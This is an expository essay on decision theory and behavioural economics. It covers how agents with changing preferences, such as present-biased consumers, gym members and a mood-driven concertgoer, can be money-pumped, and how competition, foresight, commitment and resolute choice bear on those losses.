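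On day 1 she maximises ln c₁ + ½ ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃, which ranks plans in the same order as the product c₁²c₂c₃. For her endowment, this product is 3² × 2 × 1 = 18. An arbitrageur, a trader who profits from differences in price, looks for the plan with the smallest total that gives the same product. Because she gives today twice the weight of each later day, that plan has the form (2x, x, x). Setting 4x⁴ = 18 gives x ≈ 1.46, so he offers her (2.91, 1.46, 1.46), which she is just willing to accept. The new plan totals 5.83 units instead of 6, and he keeps the other 0.17.

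She consumes her 2.91 units on day 1. On day 2 she maximises ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃, which ranks plans by c₂²c₃. Her current plan, 1.46 units on each remaining day, scores about 3.09. The plan that reaches this score with the fewest units gives her twice as much on day 2 as on day 3. If y is her day 3 consumption, then 4y³ = 3.09 and y ≈ 0.92. The arbitrageur offers her 1.84 units on day 2 and 0.92 on day 3. She accepts, and he keeps another 0.16 units.

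She ends up with (2.91, 1.84, 0.92), which is less than her endowment on each of the three days. The arbitrageur sold her day-3 consumption at a high price and bought it back at a low one, as the other trader did with the ticket. On day 1 she gave up 0.63 units of earlier consumption to get 0.46 more on day 3, a price of about 1.4 units each. On day 2 she sold 0.54 units of day-3 consumption for 0.38 units of day-2 consumption, or about 0.7 each.

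Her preferences change here with time rather than with hunger or mood, but the structure is the same, because her ranking of the same two days' consumption depends on when she is asked. Laibson models the trades as a game in which a series of monopolists each make her one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and these trades are the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium (no one's strategy relies on a threat or promise they would not carry out). A consumer who foresaw the second trade would keep her (3, 2, 1).

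### What the trader needs

Both pumps depend on several conditions:

- The agent's ranking varies with its state at choice.
- The trader can observe or predict that state, or can make offers that work without his knowing it.
- The agent can reverse its trades.
- The agent neither foresees the change nor learns from its losses.
- No rival offers the agent a better price.

The trader can profit only if the concertgoer's price for the ticket changes with her mood, and by more than the trades cost him. Her two prices differ by $20, so he can take at most $20 from her in each cycle, and he has no reason to trade if the two trades cost him $25 to arrange. One change of mood is enough for her to lose money once, but he can repeat the trades profitably only if her mood keeps changing back.

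He can leave two standing offers, one to sell at $55 and one to buy at $45, and she will accept whichever suits her mood, so he doesn't have to watch her closely. But he does need a fair idea of how far her price moves. If he offered to sell at $65 and buy at $35, she would never trade with him. If he could make only one offer a week and misjudged her mood, he might bid for the ticket while she was elated and wouldn't sell it for less than $60.

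Suppose next that the ticket carries her name and she cannot resell it. She buys it for $55 while elated, regrets it when she becomes low, and then goes to the concert. By her valuation when low she overpaid by $15, and by her valuation when elated she saved $5. The seller may have profited from her good mood, but she got a ticket for her money, so whether she lost anything depends on which valuation is used. If a box office sold tickets at $55 and refunded $45 on returns, she could again be money-pumped, losing $10 each time she bought a ticket while elated and returned it while low, and no trader would need to approach her twice.

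Foresight stops this particular pump. If she knows that she will be low next week and will then sell for $45, she can see that buying at $55 today will lose her $10. Without foresight, she might still learn from experience, since after three cycles her bank balance would be $30 lower. How quickly she learns may depend on what she believed beforehand. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, compare two kinds of borrower who overestimate their future patience. One is certain that he will be patient, so he repeatedly finds himself with preferences he had ruled out. The other only thinks impatience unlikely, so a spell of impatience does not by itself show him that his beliefs are wrong. Similarly, a concertgoer who thinks her low moods are rare could attribute each loss to an unusual week.

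Finally, suppose a second trader notices this and offers to sell at $54 and buy at $46. She goes to him instead, and the first trader responds with $53 and $47. If trading costs them nothing, they will keep improving their offers until they both buy and sell at one price, say $50. She then buys at $50 whenever she is elated and sells at $50 whenever she is low. Her preferences still change, but she no longer loses money when they do.

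### Why competition can stop the pump

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a general version of this result. In a competitive equilibrium, a consumer with time-separable preferences never makes a series of trades that strictly reduces her endowment, whatever she believes about her own future behaviour. Preferences are time-separable when the value of a plan is a sum of terms, one for each period, so that what she consumes in one period does not affect how much she wants in another. The terms may change as time passes, so the theorem covers the present-biased consumer. The table compares what she holds when she deals with a monopolist with what she holds when traders compete for her.

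| | Monopolist | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
| After the first trade | (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) |
| After the second trade | (2.91, 1.84, 0.92) | (3, 2, 1) |

In the competitive market, she swaps half a unit of day-2 consumption for half a unit on day 3. A day later she changes her mind and swaps it back at the same rate.

This is because a trade at market prices exchanges things of equal value, so her trades never change the value of her whole plan. A plan with less in every period would be worth less than her endowment, so she could only end up with it by discarding some of her wealth. With time-separable preferences, she never has a reason to do that, because she can consume now whatever she doesn't save, and doing so will not affect what she wants tomorrow.

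Without time-separability, she may have such a reason. Selden and Wei restate a counterexample of Laibson and Yariv's in which a consumer cares only about c₃ on day 1, but on day 2 maximises

ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂.

Let α be 1/2, and let a unit of consumption cost 1.5 on day 2 and 1 on days 1 and 3. If she carries wealth of 1 into day 2, she will spend it all on day 3 and have one unit then, which is what she wants on day 1. If she carries wealth of 2, she will buy a unit for day 2 and have only half a unit left for day 3. Consuming the surplus on day 1 makes things worse, because she would then spend all her remaining wealth on day 2 and keep nothing for day 3. Her best plan on day 1 is therefore to throw half her wealth away. Laibson and Yariv show that such a consumer can end up with less than her endowment was worth even at equilibrium prices.

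This restriction matters because many internal states depend on past consumption. The diner's preferences at eight o'clock depend on what she ate at six, and a smoker's craving may depend on how much he smoked last year. Such preferences are not time-separable, so the theorem does not cover them. This does not imply that a competitive market will harm people who have them, since time-separability is sufficient for the theorem's conclusion but not necessary.

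Selden and Wei prove that a competitive market also protects some effectively consistent consumers (those who spend as if their tastes never changed), even without time-separability. The three-day consumer is effectively consistent too. At any fixed market prices, she makes the same purchases as someone who always maximises

ln c₁ + ⅔ ln c₂ + ⅓ ln c₃.

With 6 units of wealth and equal prices, that person would choose exactly (3, 2, 1). But he would turn down the monopolist's first offer, which she accepts, because this function assigns 1.45 to the offer and 1.56 to the endowment. As Selden and Wei point out, effectively consistent consumers remain vulnerable to carefully chosen trades outside a market. A record of her purchases at market prices would therefore not reveal that a monopolist could exploit her.

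### Losses that remain in a market

Competition protects the consumer only if trading is cheap. Suppose the concertgoer can always buy and sell tickets at $50, but a broker charges her $1 for each trade. She now loses $2 a cycle, and rival brokers cannot undercut the fee if each trade costs them $1 to arrange. Yariv and Laibson's 2004 version of *Safety in Markets* concludes that, where trading is costly, Dutch books are plausible only when people have wrong beliefs about their own future behaviour. For example, the three-day consumer in a competitive market trades away from (3, 2, 1) and back again, so she would pay two fees for nothing. If she had known on day 1 what she would want on day 2, she would have seen that she already held the plan she would end up with.

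Even free trade at fair prices can leave her worse off in another sense. Laibson changes her endowment to (2.5, 2, 1.5). On day 1 she trades it for (3, 1.5, 1.5), and on day 2 for (3, 2, 1). Her consumption still adds up to 6, and she has more on day 1 than she started with, so this is not a Dutch book. But by her day-1 preferences, her score has fallen from 18.75 to 18. By her day-2 preferences it has fallen from 6 to 4, and on day 3 she has 1 unit instead of 1.5. On all three days, she would rather have kept what she was given. (Laibson shows that a consumer who foresees the second trade ends up with the same plan.)

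The theorem also assumes that consumers know future prices and that those prices don't change when preferences do. A whole city's change of mood might move the price of a concert ticket, though one person's would not. Selden and Wei model an economy of identical naive consumers whose tastes all change at once, and find that a bond's second-period price generally differs from the one implied by first-period prices. Someone whose moods followed the crowd's could therefore buy high and sell low, even if no trader had arranged it.

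People can also lose money by misjudging what they are trading. In *Money Pumps in the Market*, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008) study people who observe one earlier buyer of a lottery and buy a ticket if that person's experience was good. Suppose a ticket costs $10 and pays $12 six times out of ten and nothing otherwise. It is worth only $7.20 on average, but 60% of those who ask an earlier buyer will hear of a win and buy one. Rubinstein and Spiegler show that such people can be exploited in a market through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value.

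These buyers lose money because they judge a lottery by a sample of one, not because their preferences change. Laibson and Yariv allow consumers to be wrong about their own future behaviour, but someone who buys a worthless asset because a friend made money on it is wrong about the asset. This distinction matters for moods because a mood can change beliefs as well as preferences, as it did for the gloomy ticket buyer. If elation makes an investor want to own a painting more, competing dealers will sell it to him at the market price and buy it back for about the same when he has calmed down. But if he expects the price to double because he is elated, he may pay far more than anyone will give him later, however many dealers there are.

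### Contracts that keep rivals out

Competition among traders protects the concertgoer because she can go to any of them in either mood. Many contracts remove that freedom. *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) models lenders who compete to sign up borrowers. A borrower who has signed with one lender cannot deal with another, so lenders compete for her only before her preferences change.

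In a simplified version, a lender advances $120 and lets the borrower choose between repaying $90 after one month and repaying $120 after two. Suppose the burden of a payment grows with the square of its size. When the borrower signs, she gives both months equal weight, so she compares 90² = 8,100 with 120² = 14,400 and expects to pay the $90. A month later, she gives the later payment half weight, so she compares 8,100 with 7,200 and puts off paying.

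If the lender can borrow without interest, he breaks even, so no rival can offer her a loan that costs less overall. She is still worse off than she expected. She thought she was getting $120 for $90, so she may have borrowed more than she would have wanted at the true price. She also makes one payment of $120, with a burden of 14,400, when two payments of $60 would have given the lender the same amount with half the burden.

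In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, even slightly naive borrowers suffer large losses, because lenders can design the repayment options so that a borrower who slightly misjudges her future patience chooses the expensive one. They find that banning large penalties for small delays can make borrowers better off. Access to rival lenders after the first month would also help, since in their three-period model a borrower who could refinance without a fee would never repay more than she expected. But the original lender can charge her for leaving, and over a longer period she may keep putting off the search for a better loan.

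A lender who charges impatient people more is not always exploiting a mistake. In Chatterjee and Garrett's model, a borrower's patience varies at random, and only he can observe it. He knows this when he signs, and he already agrees with his later self about what he should do if he turns out to be impatient. His preferences depend on his state, but they come from one fixed ranking of plans. In equilibrium he can consume earlier when he is impatient, but on worse terms, even if his beliefs about his future patience are correct. If they are correct, no regulator who faced the same constraints as the lenders could make him better off. High charges in an impatient state therefore do not by themselves show that someone has been money-pumped, because he may have foreseen them and willingly accepted them.

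An honest rival may not win customers by warning them about charges they have not foreseen. Laibson gives an example from a 2006 paper he wrote with Xavier Gabaix. Suppose an account costs a bank $100 a year to run. Careless customers run up $60 in extra fees, which careful ones avoid with $10 worth of effort. If half the customers are careless, the fees bring in an average of $30 per customer, and competition pushes the basic charge down to $70. Careless customers then pay $130 in all, while careful ones pay $70 plus $10 worth of effort. If a rival charged a flat $100 and explained the fees, careless customers would learn to avoid them and would do better to stay at the first bank. Competition therefore holds down the bank's profits without giving anyone a reason to teach careless customers about the fees.

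### Paying for gym visits

DellaVigna and Malmendier, in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, tested whether people choose the right contract for their later behavior, using the billing and attendance records of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. At two of the clubs, people could pay $70 to $85 a month for unlimited visits until they cancelled, pay ten times the monthly fee for a year's membership, or buy a ten-visit pass for $100 without joining.

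Most people chose the monthly contract. The 866 who did so without a large subsidy from an employer paid an average of $75.26 a month over the first six months and came an average of 4.36 times a month, which works out to $17.27 a visit. 80% of them would have saved money by paying per visit for the same number of visits. Among those who had joined early enough for DellaVigna and Malmendier to follow them for several years, the average monthly member spent $1,423 in total, $614 more than the same visits would have cost with ten-visit passes.

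A wrong forecast would explain the choice. In a shopping mall survey that DellaVigna and Malmendier also ran, health club members expected to make 9.5 visits in the following month. The average in the clubs' records is 4.17. At 9.5 visits, an $80 monthly fee would have cost members about $8.40 a visit, less than with the pass.

Members were also slow to cancel. Those on the monthly contract waited an average of 2.31 full months after their last visit. They were 17% more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year, although they paid extra for the right to cancel at any time. Annual members paid over $15 a visit in their first year, but over their whole membership they lost nothing on average compared with ten-visit passes. DellaVigna and Malmendier attribute this partly to the annual contract's automatic expiry, which meant that members who did nothing stopped paying.

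The monthly members were not caught in a pump like the concertgoer's, since no one bought anything back from them. But most of them ended up with a dominated outcome, because they could have had the same visits for less money with a pass from their own club, without a better offer from a rival. Unlike the consumers in Laibson and Yariv's theorem, a member who stops going cannot sell her unused visits at the market price, so she has no way to recover her money. The same lack of resale would have protected the concertgoer from a pump.

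The records do not show why members overpaid. Some may have disliked paying for each visit, or may have signed up under pressure from sales staff. A member who knows she is lazy may also choose a flat fee so that each visit costs her nothing extra and she is more likely to go. That would explain the high price per visit, but not the forecast of 9.5 visits. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the simplest explanation is that members were overconfident, either about their future self-control or about how efficiently they would fit in visits, though both accept that persuasion by staff could account for most of the findings. The clubs recorded members' visits and payments but not how they felt on the day they joined, so the data cannot show how many signed up in an unusually energetic mood and how many were too optimistic.

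## Does foreseeing the change protect the agent?

An agent that foresees a change in its preferences must still decide what to do about it, because foresight does not prevent the change. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, set out the main options. He imagined a man who chooses the best consumption plan for the rest of his life but is free to revise it, and showed that he will generally depart from the plan even if his means and desires turn out exactly as he expected.

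At time τ, the man values a plan by adding up terms of the form

λ(t − τ) × u(c, t),

one for each date t. Here u measures how much he enjoys consuming c at t, and λ is a weight that depends only on how far away t is. Strotz's example is champagne on 26 September. The man may value it highly because that day is his birthday, which affects u, or value it more as the day approaches, which affects λ. His birthday is part of the outcome, so he can allow for it in advance. The distance depends on when someone asks him, so it works like a state at choice.

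Giving less weight to more distant days does not make a person want to revise his plan if the weight falls by the same factor each day. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, he counts day 2 twice as much as day 3 on both day 1 and day 2. The three-day consumer in the earlier examples had weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so she counted days 2 and 3 equally on day 1 but not on day 2. Strotz proved that, in his model, only weights of the form λ(t) = kᵗ guarantee that a person will never want to revise the plan.

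Strotz called a person who doesn't notice the problem a spendthrift. A person who notices it can precommit by removing some of his later options or attaching a penalty to them. Otherwise, he can do what a sophisticated chooser does and look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow".

The concertgoer protects herself in this second way when she refuses to buy a $55 ticket while elated, because she foresees that she will resell it for $45 when her mood is low.

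She saves $10 compared with a naive buyer, but while elated she would rather pay $55 for a concert she values at $60 than stay at home. She gives up that $5 gain only because she would not keep the ticket.

### Paying for a lock

Suppose the seller offers to print her name on the ticket so that she cannot resell it. While elated, she would pay up to $5 for this lock, because with it she can buy a ticket for $55 that she values at $60. When she becomes low, the ticket will be worth $40 to her, but she could sell it for $45 if her name were removed. She would then pay up to $5 to have that done.

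If the seller charges $4 for each service, her losses depend on how much she foresees.

| What she foresees | What she does | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the resale nor the release | Buys at $55, resells at $45 | $10 |
| The resale but not the release | Buys the ticket and the lock for $59, later pays $4 for release and resells at $45 | $18 |
| Both | Buys nothing | $0 |

A little foresight is therefore worse for her than none. The naive buyer sees no need for a lock, while the buyer who predicts her mood but not the seller's next offer pays $8 for a lock that turns out to be useless. Laibson points out that a commitment contract works only if no third party can undo it, and here the seller himself has a reason to do so.

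If nobody can remove the lock, she pays $59 in all and goes to the concert. Strotz thought such spending sensible. He took his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest, and he thought savings schemes with poor returns were popular for the same reason. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) describes the opposing intuition that a person who pays for commitment buys only what she could have had for free by resisting temptation.

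Whether the $4 is a loss depends on what we compare it with. Compared with having no ticket, her elated self has gained $1 and her low self thinks she has lost $19. Compared with keeping an unlocked ticket, she is $4 worse off by her preferences in either mood, and only her own later choice would have stopped her from keeping it. Someone who buys a bicycle lock also pays for security she would have free in a town without thieves, and we do not say that the locksmith has money-pumped her. The concertgoer's case is less clear because her lock protects the ticket from her own later self. The lock is a fair purchase if only the outcomes she would actually reach count as available, but if every outcome she could reach by some series of choices counts, she has bought a dominated outcome.

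Besides costing money, locks remove options. Strotz argued that people don't precommit more often because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and will pay to keep their options open. If the concertgoer has a probability q of falling ill and being unable to go, a locked ticket is worth 60(1 − q) dollars to her while she is elated. At q = 1/12 this is exactly $55, the price of the ticket, so she would gain nothing even from a free lock.

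### A market outcome that every self ranks lower

A sophisticated agent can also do badly when nobody sells locks and every price is fair. In Laibson's competitive market, the naive three-day consumer started with (2.5, 2, 1.5) and traded it for (3, 2, 1), a worse outcome by her preferences on all three days. The sophisticated consumer reasons carefully and ends up with the same outcome.

She knows that on day 2 she will divide whatever is left so that she consumes twice as much on that day as on the next. If she plans to consume x on day 3, she will therefore consume 2x on day 2 and 6 − 3x on day 1. Her day-1 score, c₁²c₂c₃, becomes

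(6 − 3x)² × 2x²,

which is highest at x = 1. That gives (3, 2, 1) and a score of 18, although her endowment scores 18.75.

She cannot secure the higher score by refusing to trade on day 1. On day 2 she would still have 2 units for that day and 1.5 for the next, and she would exchange them for 2.33 and 1.17, reducing her day-1 score to 17.0. Because her later self is free to trade in the market, she cannot keep her original endowment. Even an agent with perfect foresight can therefore avoid a Dutch book and still suffer a loss.

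This result does not depend on Laibson's choice of numbers. In *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, Shefrin (2025) proves that when people discount steeply over the near future and more gently over the distant future (hyperbolic discounting), there is always a plan that every self ranks above the one a sophisticated chooser follows. That plan has the same total consumption, but less on every date before the last. For example, a sophisticated chooser who follows (3, 2, 1) could move to (2.9, 1.95, 1.15). Her day-1 score would rise from 18 to 18.9, her day-2 score would rise from 4 to 4.4, and she would consume more on day 3. According to Shefrin, Menahem Yaari proved a similar result for a person eating a cake who becomes more impatient with every bite, so the result also holds for an internal state that depends on past consumption.

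Laibson points out that a binding commitment on day 1 would solve the problem if the agent is sophisticated enough to want one and unlikely to make a mistake she cannot undo. But her day-1 self would lock in the plan she prefers, (3, 1.5, 1.5), rather than the endowment. That plan scores 20.25 on day 1, but her day-2 self would score it at 3.4, below both the endowment (6) and the market outcome (4).

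The same kind of loss can occur without a market. In an example from *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, a woman on her coffee break wants to watch one episode of a television show, but would rather watch none than two. After one episode she will want another, and after the second she will wish she had stopped at one. If she foresees this, she watches nothing, although at every moment she prefers one episode to none.

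Shefrin draws a further consequence from a decision tree with the same structure, which the economist Peter Hammond published in 1976. If the second episode were not available, the woman would watch the first. Adding an option that she never takes therefore changes her choice from one episode to none. A person who picked the highest-ranked outcome on a fixed list would not do this, so a sophisticated chooser may predict herself perfectly and still not choose as if she had one fixed utility function.

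### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed in 1990 that an agent could avoid these losses by being resolute, which means picking the plan with the best outcome and sticking to it. The woman on her coffee break would watch one episode and go back to work. The concertgoer would buy an unlocked ticket for $55 and turn down the $45 when she was low.

McClennen held that resoluteness is justified when every successive self does at least as well as it would under sophisticated choice and at least one does better, so earlier preferences do not always prevail. The television example meets this test because the woman always prefers one episode to none. The ticket example meets it only if the lock is for sale. Without a lock, the sophisticated concertgoer buys nothing, and her low self prefers that to having paid $55 for a ticket she values at $40. If an irremovable lock is available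 for $4, she would pay $59 in total, and in both moods she would rather have paid $55.

Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, gives a case in which the change comes from news instead of mood. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent dislikes unknown odds. In a version with small round sums, she can take either of these offers:

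- $1 now, plus $100 if a coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if it lands tails and the ball is yellow.
- A choice after the coin has landed, between $100 if the ball is red and a sure $2 plus a bet. The bet pays $100 on black after heads, or on yellow after tails.

The first offer gives her exactly a one-in-three chance of the $100, because the coin cancels out the unknown mix of colours. Waiting and then taking the $2 pays $1 more, however the coin lands and whichever ball is drawn. But once the coin has landed, the odds of the black or yellow bet are unknown, so she would bet on red instead if she dislikes unknown odds enough to forgo $2. Since she foresees this, she expects waiting to give her a one-in-three chance of $100, and she takes the first offer because it gives her the same chance plus $1. A resolute chooser would wait, take the $2 and do better in every case.

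The main objection to resoluteness is that it requires the agent to act against her present preferences. After the first episode, the woman wants to watch the second. If rationality means serving the preferences one has, she seems to have every reason to watch it. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* examines two replies and rejects both.

The philosopher David Gauthier proposed that we assess an agent's policies instead of her separate acts. Even while tempted, the woman can see that keeping her resolution is better than never having made one, because without it she would have watched nothing. But by her preferences at that moment, a policy of watching both episodes would have been better still. The temptation has changed the standard by which she compares policies, so she cannot conclude that stopping is the best policy.

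The other reply treats successive selves as partners who all gain from cooperating, like two farmers who help each other with the harvest. But the later self is either a separate person who never agreed to the bargain or the same person, who has changed her mind about its terms.

Stopping after one episode has a simpler defence if the woman wants to finish her work all along and only loses sight of this for a few minutes while the credits roll. Stopping then serves what she really wants even during those minutes, and defending it requires no theory of resoluteness. If her desires really do change, the objection still stands.

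According to Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight*, McClennen also gives a different answer, that adopting a plan changes how the agent later evaluates her options. After one episode, a resolute woman prefers to stop, so she does not act against her preferences. Rabinowicz accepts that people can influence themselves in this way, more easily over short periods than long ones, but he regards this ability as useful rather than required by rationality. He recommends that an agent consider only the plans she expects to carry out if she adopts them. On this view, a concertgoer should buy the ticket for $55 if she knows that she keeps her resolutions, and should refuse or buy a lock if she knows that she breaks them.

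Jaffray also asks why successive selves should cooperate. He notes in favour of cooperation that they share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another. That may be true of the woman on her coffee break, but it is less obviously true of someone whose moods are months apart and who remembers little of what she felt in the last one.

### When foresight makes no difference to spending

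In Laibson's market, the naive and the sophisticated consumer both end up with (3, 2, 1) because their logarithmic utility leads them to consume half their wealth on day 1 however they expect to divide the rest. Robert Pollak pointed out this property of logarithmic utility in 1968. He also used it to show that a consistent planner must consider the whole remaining future, not only how steeply he discounts at the present moment, as Strotz had thought. The three-day consumer eats two-thirds as much on day 2 as on day 1, but with a fourth day to provide for, weighted the same as the other later days, she would eat three-quarters as much.

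Selden and Wei call a plan effectively consistent if two conditions hold at all prices and levels of wealth. The naive and sophisticated chooser must end up consuming the same amounts, and a single unchanging utility function must lead to those amounts too. Their first example shows that utility need not be logarithmic. In one version of it, the consumer's two utility functions are

U⁽¹⁾ = (c₁c₂)^(1/4) + (c₁c₃)^(1/2)

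U⁽²⁾ = −1/c₂ − 1/c₃.

Suppose she has 3 units of wealth and every price is 1. In period 1 her favourite plan is (1.5, 0.375, 1.125), which leaves most of her savings for the last period. In period 2 she cares equally about the two remaining periods, so she divides her savings evenly and ends up with (1.5, 0.75, 0.75).

A sophisticated consumer foresees the even division but still consumes 1.5 in period 1. Her period-1 utility depends only on the products c₁c₂ and c₁c₃. However she divides her savings, these products add up to c₁(3 − c₁), which is largest when c₁ is 1.5. The naive and sophisticated consumer therefore act alike in both periods, and they consume the same amounts as someone who always maximises

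c₁c₂c₃ / (c₂ + c₃).

An observer could still tell the two consumers apart by what they buy in advance. If they save by buying bonds that mature in each later period, the naive consumer will buy 0.375 units of the period-2 bond and 1.125 of the later one, then trade some of the later bond for period-2 consumption. The sophisticated consumer will buy 0.75 of each and won't need to trade again, so her foresight saves her the fee if trading is costly.

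For most utility functions, foresight does change what a person consumes, and Shefrin points out that it can lead her to consume either more or less on day 1. Suppose the three-day consumer has 6 units and her enjoyment of each day's consumption is √c instead of ln c. She consumes 4 units on day 1 if she is naive, but 4.14 if she is sophisticated, because she knows that her day-2 self will take too much of anything she saves. If her enjoyment is instead −1/c, which heavily penalizes very low consumption, she consumes 2.49 units on day 1 if she is naive and 2.46 if she is sophisticated, because she saves more to make sure that enough is left for day 3.

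### A pump that works despite foresight

An agent with cyclic preferences that never change can lose money even if it reasons backwards. The agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and that starts with C, escaped the simplest pump by buying B for a cent and refusing the next trade. Rabinowicz found that the trader can overcome this defence by making an offer in each of three rounds and, if the agent refuses, repeating the offer in the next round.

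In the last round, the agent will accept whatever he offers, because he always offers something it prefers to what it holds. In the second round, it knows it will trade once more either way, so accepting will take it two steps round the cycle and refusing will take it one. It accepts, because it always prefers the item one step further on, even for an extra cent. In the first round, accepting leads to C for three cents, and refusing leads to A for two. It prefers C, so it makes all three trades and pays three cents for what it already had.

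Some philosophers object to this use of backward induction. Rejecting the first offer would be irrational by the agent's own standards. Yet when the agent works out what would happen after a rejection, it assumes that it would be perfectly rational from then on. It might instead take the rejection as evidence that it could not trust itself to act rationally later.

To meet this objection, *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) introduced the reordered offers described earlier, in which the agent starts with A and immediately pays a cent to keep it. At each point, the choice reached by backward induction ends the dealings, so the argument doesn't need to assume that the agent stays rational after an irrational move. If going on past the first offer were rational, the agent would still be rational at the second and would take B. But it prefers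 A minus a cent to B, so going on was not rational.

The trader can also make the series much longer. Suppose the agent will always pay an extra cent to get the option it prefers, however much it has already paid. The last offer is C for one cent, the one before it B for two cents, the one before that A for three cents, and so on back to a first offer of A for $1,000,000.02. Reasoning backwards, the agent prefers each offer to the one that would follow it. It therefore accepts the first and pays over a million dollars to keep what it had.

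This case, like Gustafsson's others, involves an agent whose preferences never change, so it does not transfer directly to the concertgoer. A trader can exploit her only if her moods come in the right order and at the right times.

One of Rabinowicz's results does carry over. If an agent can end the dealings by refusing the first offer, and it correctly predicts its later choices, it will never end up with something it initially ranked below what it started with. The proof uses only the agent's ranking at the first choice, so it holds whatever the agent's later preferences are. The concertgoer could end the dealings this way, because without a ticket she would have nothing to sell when she was low.

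Suppose instead that she already owns a ticket and knows that next week the trader will offer to buy one for $45, whatever she does now. Today, while she is elated and values the concert at $60, he offers her a second ticket for $55. She can use only one. If she refuses, she will sell her only ticket next week and have $45. If she accepts, she will sell the spare next week and still have a ticket, at a net cost of $10. She currently values that outcome at $50, which is more than $45, so she accepts. Although she foresaw all of this, she ends up with the one ticket she started with and $10 less.

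Rabinowicz describes a similar scheme for changing beliefs. An agent thinks that some claim has a probability of 3/4 if a certain event occurs, but knows that, if it does, her own confidence in the claim will be only 1/2. That might happen if she expected to become unreasonably gloomy. She gives the event a probability of 1/5. A bookmaker offers her two bets now:

- A bet that costs $1 and pays $5 if her confidence falls to 1/2.
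- A bet that costs $15 and pays $20 if the claim is true, with a refund if her confidence does not fall.

If her confidence falls, he later offers a third bet that amounts to buying back the second for $10. Each bet is fair by her beliefs when he offers it. If her confidence doesn't fall, she loses $1 on the first bet. If it does, she gains $4 on the first and loses $5 on the resale.

She could avoid the loss by refusing the first two bets, if that stopped the bookmaker from returning. But if he will offer the third bet anyway, and adds a few cents to make each bet slightly better than fair, refusing the early bets doesn't help her. She knows she will accept the third, so she accepts all three and is certain to lose money.

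Foreseeing a change in its preferences or beliefs therefore protects an agent only if it can put itself out of the trader's reach. Even when it cannot, it may lose less than an agent with cyclic preferences. A single change of mood can cost the concertgoer at most $20, whereas the agent with cyclic preferences may lose a million dollars even if its preferences never change.

The two losses also have different causes. Rabinowicz compares an agent that changes over time to a married couple who own things jointly but trade separately. Suppose the wife prefers y to x and x to z, while the husband prefers z to y. The wife will pay a trader to swap x for y, the husband will pay to swap y for z, and the wife will pay to swap z back for x. Neither spouse has cyclic preferences. The trader profits because the spouses disagree about y and z and each can trade without the other's consent.

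## What happens when someone can cause the change?

A trader who can change the concertgoer's mood doesn't have to wait for it to change. He sells her a ticket for $55 while she is elated, does something to make her low, and buys the ticket back for $45. If it costs him $3 to lower her spirits and $3 to raise them again, he clears $4 a cycle. Inducing the moods pays whenever a full cycle costs him less than the $10 gap between his prices. (Psychologists have moved people's buying and selling prices with nothing more than short film clips.)

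If he has to wait for her mood to change and she goes through one full cycle a year, he can take only $10 a year from her. If he can cause the changes and put her through a cycle every day, she loses $300 in the month before the concert. He also no longer has to guess which mood she is in, because he caused it.

Foresight based on her past moods can fail her too. Suppose that, while elated, she thinks she will become low before the concert with probability q, and knows that she would then sell for $45. By her present preferences, a $55 ticket gains her

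60(1 − q) + 45q − 55 = 5 − 15q

dollars, so she should buy if q is below 1/3. If her moods come by chance and q is 1/10, buying gains her $3.50 on average. A trader who can make her low raises q to 1, and the same purchase loses her $10. Her estimate was accurate only while nobody had a reason to interfere. To stay safe, she has to predict what other people will do to her moods as well as how they usually run, and an offer to buy back the ticket she has just bought should make her suspicious.

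Competing traders would still protect her, because a trader who had to match his rivals' prices would get nothing back for changing her mood.

### Manipulation without a money pump

If an agent predicts its states correctly, a fixed utility function U(x, s) protects it from money pumps, but not from someone else imposing a change of state on it.

Suppose the diner has eaten and is walking home when a restaurant blows the smell of roast lamb into the street and makes her hungry again. Being full without lamb is worth $0 to her, being hungry without lamb is worth −$10, and being hungry with lamb is worth $5. Once she is hungry, the lamb is therefore worth $15 to her, and she pays $12 for it. She made the right choice at the counter and her ranking never changed, but she ends up $7 worse off than before she smelled the lamb, because the smell made her $10 worse off and buying the meal recovered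 only $3 of that.

If she did not mind hunger for its own sake, being hungry without lamb would be worth 0 and the same trick would leave her $3 better off. So we can settle whether an agent with a fixed function was harmed by comparing what it got with what it would have had if left alone.

Control over the agent's state also gives control over its behaviour. The canteen customer takes lamb when he is hungry and coffee when he is full, so a caterer who can make him hungry or full can decide which he takes. The caterer might do this because the coffee supplier pays him, and he never has to make the customer a bad offer. He can't get the customer to take ice cream from the full menu, because the customer doesn't choose it in either state. But if each option were the customer's favourite in some state that the caterer could induce, the caterer could get him to choose any of them.

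When the agent's ranking itself changes, we can ask whether the result is bad according to both its earlier and later preferences. It is in the ticket pump, which leaves the concertgoer with no ticket and $10 less. But if a seller cheers her up and sells her a ticket that she cannot resell, she has overpaid only according to the preferences she has when her mood is low. The test doesn't settle this case, and a manipulator who wants her approval only has to make sure that the new mood lasts.

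### Nudges that change the values by which people judge them

Governments face a version of this problem when they use nudges, which change how a choice is presented to make one option more likely without removing the others. For example, a menu might list the healthy dishes first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, count a nudge as legitimate if the person would be glad of it afterwards, given full information, time to reflect and no errors of reasoning.

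In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) discusses an objection that L. A. Paul and Sunstein raised against this test. Suppose a woman prefers to remain child-free, and her government nudges her into adopting. She comes to love the child and is then glad of the nudge, because it changed her values. In a harsher version from *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021), the government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail, and the parent is still glad when she finds out.

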